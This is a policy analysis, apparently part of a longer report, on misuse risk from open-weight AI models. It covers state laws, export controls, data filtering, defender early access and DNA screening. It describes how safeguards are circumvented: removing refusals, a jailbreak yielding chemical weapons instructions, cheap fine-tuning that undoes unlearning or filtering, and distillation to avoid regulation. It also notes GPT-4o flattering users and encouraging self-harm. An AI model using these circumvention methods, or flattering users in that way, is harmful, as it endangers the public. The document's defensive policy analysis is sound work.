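The three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They contain no general exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible in these states, wherever the developer is based. A handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

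A capable open-weight model can fall well below that level. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Take an invented model that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

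6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

That is about a fourteenth of the states' threshold and also below the EU's. The estimate leaves out later training, which can add a lot, but a developer that uses computing power efficiently could still produce a dangerous model that none of these laws presumes to be dangerous.

Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's answers, could give the student much of a regulated model's ability while leaving it unregulated under New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act's definition of a regulated model had a separate provision for distilled models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision, so the definition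 now depends only on computing power. A developer must include the computing power for later training it applies to an existing model, but distillation does not obviously add the computing power used to train the teacher.

The laws also usually don't cover people who alter downloaded models. In California, whether someone counts as a frontier developer depends on how much computing power they have used or plan to use for training. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and shares the result needs very little computing power.

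California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require new laws. It wanted to avoid burdening small companies, which is reasonable when only the leading models are dangerous. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but its task is to keep them focused on the frontier. If the threshold rose as leading models grew, a model could fall outside the law without having become any safer.

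The laws also leave out harm spread over many incidents. If criminals used a model in 1,000 ransomware attacks that each destroyed $2 million of property, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold. Some open-weight models are already adequate for this kind of misuse.

All three states require annual public reporting by a state body, which is the closest they come to assessing a total:

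| State | First report due | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2027 | Combined, anonymous information about serious incidents |
| New York | January 2028 | The same, plus whatever the responsible office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models |
| Illinois (bill text) | January 2029 | The same as New York |

A count of past incidents is useful, but it provides little information about a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet. The count also depends on reports from developers, and someone running GLM-5.3 on a rented server has no reason to file one.

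Developers in these states may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk "from [their] frontier models". This should deter a company from exaggerating how well its safeguards work. It does less to prevent false assurance about overall risk, because a developer's statement about its own models can be accurate.

### Voluntary federal measures

Federal policy has been more permissive. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. It based this advice on marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add beyond closed models and existing technology. The advice was defensible at the time, but it came two years before anyone could download a model that builds working browser exploits.

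In 2026 the White House set up voluntary reviews of some closed models for hacking risk. The reviews do not yet include open models, according to The Next Web, which cites another outlet's coverage. The executive order sets no computing-power threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. The scope could therefore change without a new law.

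Leaving open models out of pre-release review would be a strange choice if the aim is to protect the public from hacking. Nobody can recall published weights, so reviewing a model before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. CAISI tests open-weight models, so the government knows something about what they can do, but this doesn't give it a say in whether a company publishes the weights.

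The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies has a similar limit. It is not legally binding and covers only the companies that signed it, so it may improve their conduct but cannot restrain developers that did not sign.

### Export controls before and after release

The government can act much more forcefully against a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The department treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

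An order like this would do little about an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, as Khawam notes. The June order affected two of the better-guarded models on the market. Anyone who depended on them, including defenders, had to find an alternative, and an attacker could choose a model the order did not cover. The government displaced users on a large scale, though nobody has measured how many moved or where they went.

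Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right points, and the promising ones come before a model is published. A government can try to keep a rival developer from getting advanced chips or stealing weights, and it can help companies block distillation. The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is weak evidence that such measures can slow a developer down, though at best they delay the next release.

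### Whether to restrict open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. According to CBS News, the signatories accepted that the models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that open weights make AI more accessible, increase transparency and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

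Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic earns money when customers cannot get an equally good model for free. Their arguments are still worth considering because part of the dispute is about facts.

The letter is persuasive about defence, as Hugging Face's experience after the break-in shows, and it is right that outsiders can study an open model more freely. Its argument about repair is weaker, because finding a flaw does not fix the copies people already have. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and obtained instructions for chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem and had not heard back. Even if Moonshot repairs the model, someone misusing an old copy has no reason to replace it, whereas users of ordinary software usually want the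 repair.

Even someone who agrees with Amodei about safeguards has reason to doubt that a ban in one country would work. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model gives an attacker 7 units of help and the best American one gives 6. If the United States bans the American model, attackers who can switch to the Chinese one still get 7, while the American model's legitimate users are hurt. This displacement limits what one country can do, much as it limits what one developer can do.

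The result changes if the American model would give 9. A ban would then withhold 2 units from attackers until another open model caught up, which could be valuable if an attack needs 8. This suggests restricting only models that would clearly exceed the best open weights at a dangerous task. But a government that used the latest foreign release as its baseline would face the same drift as companies. If it used a fixed danger level instead, it might hold back American developers long after foreign ones had passed that level. A country acting alone can't avoid both problems, which is a good argument for agreeing on limits with the countries that produce the strongest open models.

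At present this mainly means China, whose government has favoured open weights. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" and also warned about the pace of AI. The Wire China suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary, although open weights have suited China's AI industry until now.

A speech and a magazine's judgement are weak evidence that policy will change. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford University said that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 was more concrete, but it was the company's own decision. A Chinese rule against publishing the most dangerous models would probably protect people in other countries more than an American rule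 would, because the leading open-weight models would improve more slowly, lengthening the capability lag everywhere.

### Who is responsible for the total

US rules do not require anyone to estimate the total risk from all available models. State offices count incidents, and federal reviewers look at individual models from companies that volunteer. In Europe, the AI Office has the best information, but an estimate based on reports from companies covered by EU rules would miss models that fall below the threshold or whose developers do not report.

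A single developer is a poor choice to estimate the total misuse risk from all models, partly because it has an interest in the answer. It can argue that its own safeguards hardly matter if the total is high mainly because of rivals, or claim some of the credit if the total is low. A public body would have fewer such conflicts, although a government that wants its own AI industry to win would not be wholly neutral.

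The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to providing public evidence that covers many developers. It gives open and closed models the same tasks, so its results don't depend on companies' own claims, and it can repeat the tests as new models appear. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. Governments can use this estimate to judge roughly how long they have to prepare after a closed model gains a new hacking ability, which is very useful for planning software repairs.

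But a comparison of models is not an estimate of total risk. In simple terms, the expected number of successful attacks is

R = Σᵢ nᵢpᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of attacks people attempt with model i, pᵢ is the chance that such an attack succeeds, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all models. AISI's tests provide evidence about pᵢ, though not a direct measurement, because its simulated networks mostly lack defenders. They provide none about nᵢ.

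Suppose people attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year with an open-weight model and 1% succeed, for a total of 10. A better model doubles the success rate to 2%. If the number of attempts stays the same, 20 attacks succeed. If arrests and better monitoring by cloud companies cut attempts to 400, 8 succeed. AISI would get the same test results in both cases, even though the number of successful attacks doubled in the first and fell by a fifth in the second. Governments have even less evidence about biological weapons, where a single successful attack could matter more than thousands of cyberattacks.

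A public body could fill some of these gaps by combining model tests, developers' records of blocked misuse, victims' reports, and trials that measure how much current open-weight models help novices. Police and hospitals would have to record whether AI played a part in an attack, though they often cannot tell. The resulting estimate would be rough, and for rare catastrophes it might be little better than an expert guess. Still, publishing it every year with the same method could show whether total risk was rising, which no company's safety report can do. New York's office already has the authority to start, because its annual report may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

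## Defences that hold whichever model is used

Once attackers can download an equally good model, a developer's refusals no longer protect the public from most of them. Until then, the best models available to attackers have safeguards, which gives other people time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

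Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Helping a novice make smallpox is a fixed level of ability, and it stays just as dangerous after better models appear. A government that wanted to keep this ability from terrorists forever would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and every landowner is a suspect. Nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Toner therefore prefers to delay the spread of an ability and use the time to build defences.

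Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leading developers can stay ahead while abilities spread. In their model, a developer that spends i dollars on computing gets performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. As a result, a given performance costs less over time (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

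Suppose each dollar buys ten times as much effective training every two years, and training a model with a dangerous ability at first costs $100 million. Four years later it costs $1 million, which far more groups can afford. A leader that still spends $100 million now gets what would have cost $10 billion at the start. It is no longer the only developer with the old ability, but it probably has a better model, which it can use for defence. The lead shrinks if extra performance stops being useful for the task, and publishing a model's weights lets everyone else avoid the cost of training it.

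The buffer can be longer than the capability lag. If a developer foresees an ability three months before its model has it, and open-weight models gain it five months after the developer's model does, defenders have eight months to prepare. Better forecasting therefore helps as much as slower release. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens.

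*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given AI ability has spread to a given extent. For misuse, that means asking whether a measure still works against an attacker who has an unguarded model, which refusals and account bans do not.

### Filtering what open-weight models learn

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, and a little fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can bring it out again. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge after the main training. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A more promising idea is to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

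In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology. They listed key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and flagged any training document containing at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total in the main training phase. A weaker version used a classifier in the final phase to put harmless documents back, which added less than 1% to the computation. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters.

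The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless facts, used as substitutes for dangerous ones. A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without the relevant knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version that never showed the model the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not measurably reduce their ability in unrelated subjects.

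The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier defences usually fail within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the best rival method.

Unlike refusals, a filter keeps some of its effect after someone downloads the model. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing.

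The harder part may be finding the text. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material should be harder to collect. This would mainly hinder the first attacker, because later ones can download the restored model if the first shares it.

An attacker can also paste the missing information into the conversation. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is true of a trained biologist, but a novice may need the model to explain the passage.

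### Newer results on filtering

Filtering seems to get more effective as models grow, which matters because the leading open-weight models are more than a hundred times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

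The 7,000 figure applies to a model that nobody has tampered with, so it doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo. Rathi and Radford found their method about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning technique.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to become worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. At one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, the price would rise to $1,000, which wouldn't stop an organised group, though having to find 20 times as much specialist text might.

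Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments are less encouraging. They studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and which developers typically release with open weights. After removing viral proteins from the training data, they restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing sequences, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. An attacker would have no trouble finding the data here, because the sequences came from a public database.

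The filter's effect also varied between virus families. In the largest model, filtering reduced the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.34 for retroviruses, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. These averages came from only six and nine tests, respectively. Still, a developer that reported only the average for all viruses could easily give false assurance about the particular virus an attacker wanted.

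The details of the filtering method also matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI found its filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

### Why filtering suits hacking badly

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking, however, depends heavily on general programming skill. A model must understand how a fault in a program arises to repair it, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A developer could remove published exploits and hacking manuals, but removing the underlying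 skill would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main customers.

In hacking, the attacker can also often give the model the information that a filter would withhold. For open-source software, an attacker can provide both the vulnerable program and its patch, as ExploitBench does. A model with good programming skills could work out much of the rest from that code.

An attacker who finds that one model lacks knowledge of a subject can download another. Filtering training data remains more effective than refusal training after a model is downloaded, but it does no more to stop people from switching models.

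### Early access for defenders

Patching software avoids this problem, because no model can exploit a flaw once users have installed the patch. Giving defenders time to patch is the main reason to let them use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Restricting access to the model gave defenders a head start of about four months.

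The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how many have been fixed. Someone has to confirm each report, write a repair and test it, and the user then has to install it. If defenders found 10,000 flaws at once and software makers repaired 1,500 a month, 4,000 flaws would remain after four months and none after seven. AISI estimates the lag on hacking at four to seven months, so on these invented numbers patching might or might not keep pace.

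Repairing 60% of the flaws does not prevent 60% of attacks because, as Zhang notes, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to guard every route. The repairs do make attackers search longer for a flaw that still works, which should stop some people with little time or money.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. A programme like Glasswing may therefore increase the danger to people who install updates late, at least once an open-weight model can turn fixes into exploits. Getting published fixes installed sooner is as useful as finding more flaws.

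Patching can probably keep up for software that updates itself and has a rich company behind it. Epoch AI's failure to break Chrome is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that early access to Mythos Preview was the reason. Patching is less likely to keep up for factory equipment, hospital devices and programs maintained by a single volunteer, because their owners may not install a patch within a year, let alone four months.

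Leading developers have some lasting advantages over attackers. They will usually have the next model first, and Pilz and colleagues add that developers can afford to run many more copies of it than a small group of attackers can. But Pilz and colleagues also doubt that companies will build enough defences unprompted, and suggest that governments may have to pay for them. Some defensive systems would need access to sensitive networks and permission to act on them without human approval, which creates new risks.

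### Who gets to be a defender

Early access favours the organisations that a developer chooses. There is a good case for starting with the makers of widely used software, since fixing a flaw in a browser protects everyone who installs the update, including hospitals outside the programme. But those hospitals cannot use the model to search their own specialised software for flaws, and a small security company outside the programme cannot use the model either, even if a larger competitor can.

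Thinking Machines acknowledges that widening access also adds risk, because each additional user might misuse the model or lose control of an account. It suggests intermediate steps, such as monitored access, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and vetting defenders, and says these steps must move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

Letting a government choose the defenders instead wouldn't necessarily be fairer. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that government review of AI releases is unlikely to bring reliable safety benefits if its standards are unknown and its legal authority is contested. The same objection applies to a company's private list. Publishing the criteria and reserving places for hospitals, utilities and volunteers who maintain important software would help.

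### Screening DNA orders

An AI model can explain how to build a virus but cannot supply the materials. Toner therefore recommends controls at the point where someone tries to obtain them, as do Pilz and colleagues, and both give DNA synthesis screening as an example. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If they find a match, their staff can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

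Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, from GLM-5.3 or from a textbook. It may become more valuable as models improve, because more people will have the knowledge and lack only the material.

The first weakness is incomplete coverage. Toner mentions the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They required laboratories with federal research funding to buy from companies that screen, so an attacker with private money could buy from one that didn't. A rule that covered the sellers would be stronger than one that covered only some buyers, but it still wouldn't apply to sellers in other countries.

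Displacement happens among DNA companies as it does among AI developers. If nine companies screen orders and a tenth does not, a determined buyer will look for the tenth. But a DNA company has premises and ships physical goods to an address, so a government can inspect it. Once the company starts screening, its customers from then on face the check, whereas an open-weight developer's improved safeguards don't affect copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

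Screening also misses some routes. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine does not need to order DNA. Someone could split an order for a sequence among several companies, none of which would see enough to recognise it unless they compared records. Others could steal a sample of a pathogen or collect one from nature, and most chemical weapons involve no DNA.

AI could weaken screening too. A check that looks for similarity to known sequences may miss a protein redesigned to do the same job with a different sequence. Models that help with such design can be small. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a protein predictor that took about 10²⁰ operations to train. That is a millionth of the threshold in the American state laws, so those laws would not cover a model like it. Screeners will need tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and will have to keep improving them.

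Other defences against disease don't depend on recognising the attacker's order. Toner lists stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. These would also help against a natural pandemic, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt the danger from AI. However, most take years to build.

### Sharing information about threats

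Developers of closed models can warn one another about users they have banned. Anthropic did this after it found the platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude. A warning lets another company search for the same customer or the same pattern of requests, which makes switching between closed models riskier for the attacker.

With a downloaded model, nobody can act on the warning. The developer cannot even trace an incident to a particular user, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains. A hosting company could close a user's account, but someone who runs the model on a private machine doesn't have one. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone.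 It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Information about the attack is more useful than information about the account. A developer that learns what a piece of malware looks like or which flaw it exploits can warn the likely victims, who can then block the attack whichever model wrote the malware. The protection may be brief if the attacker keeps rewriting the malware, as one Russian group did with Claude.

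Much of this information comes from monitoring closed models, so developers will have less to share as attackers move to downloaded ones. Victims' reports will matter more, but victims see only the end of an attack and miss the weeks of preparation that a developer might have noticed.

### When the buffer is too short

A lead over less-guarded models only gives people time to build defences, and they may waste it. If a defence takes twelve months to build and the lead lasts eight, the public is unprotected for four months even if work starts immediately, and for ten months if it starts six months late. The AI developer usually gets the first warning, but hospitals, power companies and health ministries have to do most of the work, and they may not have the money or believe the forecast.

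Toner does not claim that her strategy will succeed. She worries that AI may advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or that critical infrastructure will prove too hard to overhaul in time. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would end the buffer even if developers held back their next models.

Some harms may have no good defence, however long a lead defenders have. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology greatly favours the attacker, and that even with a very capable protein model, defenders may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a drug needs testing, manufacture and delivery to each patient. The researchers want governments to be ready to restrict the spread of AI abilities like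 these. Toner accepts limited delays of this kind, so she disagrees with them less than her title implies.

Developers could consider how well prepared society is when deciding whether to release a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, includes society's resilience among four factors for setting limits on risk. Under this approach, a developer might hold back a model now and publish it safely once defences have improved. But the developer would have to judge the readiness of hospitals and software makers it does not run, while under competitive pressure to publish. Few of the organisations that need to prepare for a model like GLM-5.3 could do much in the two weeks Z.ai allowed.
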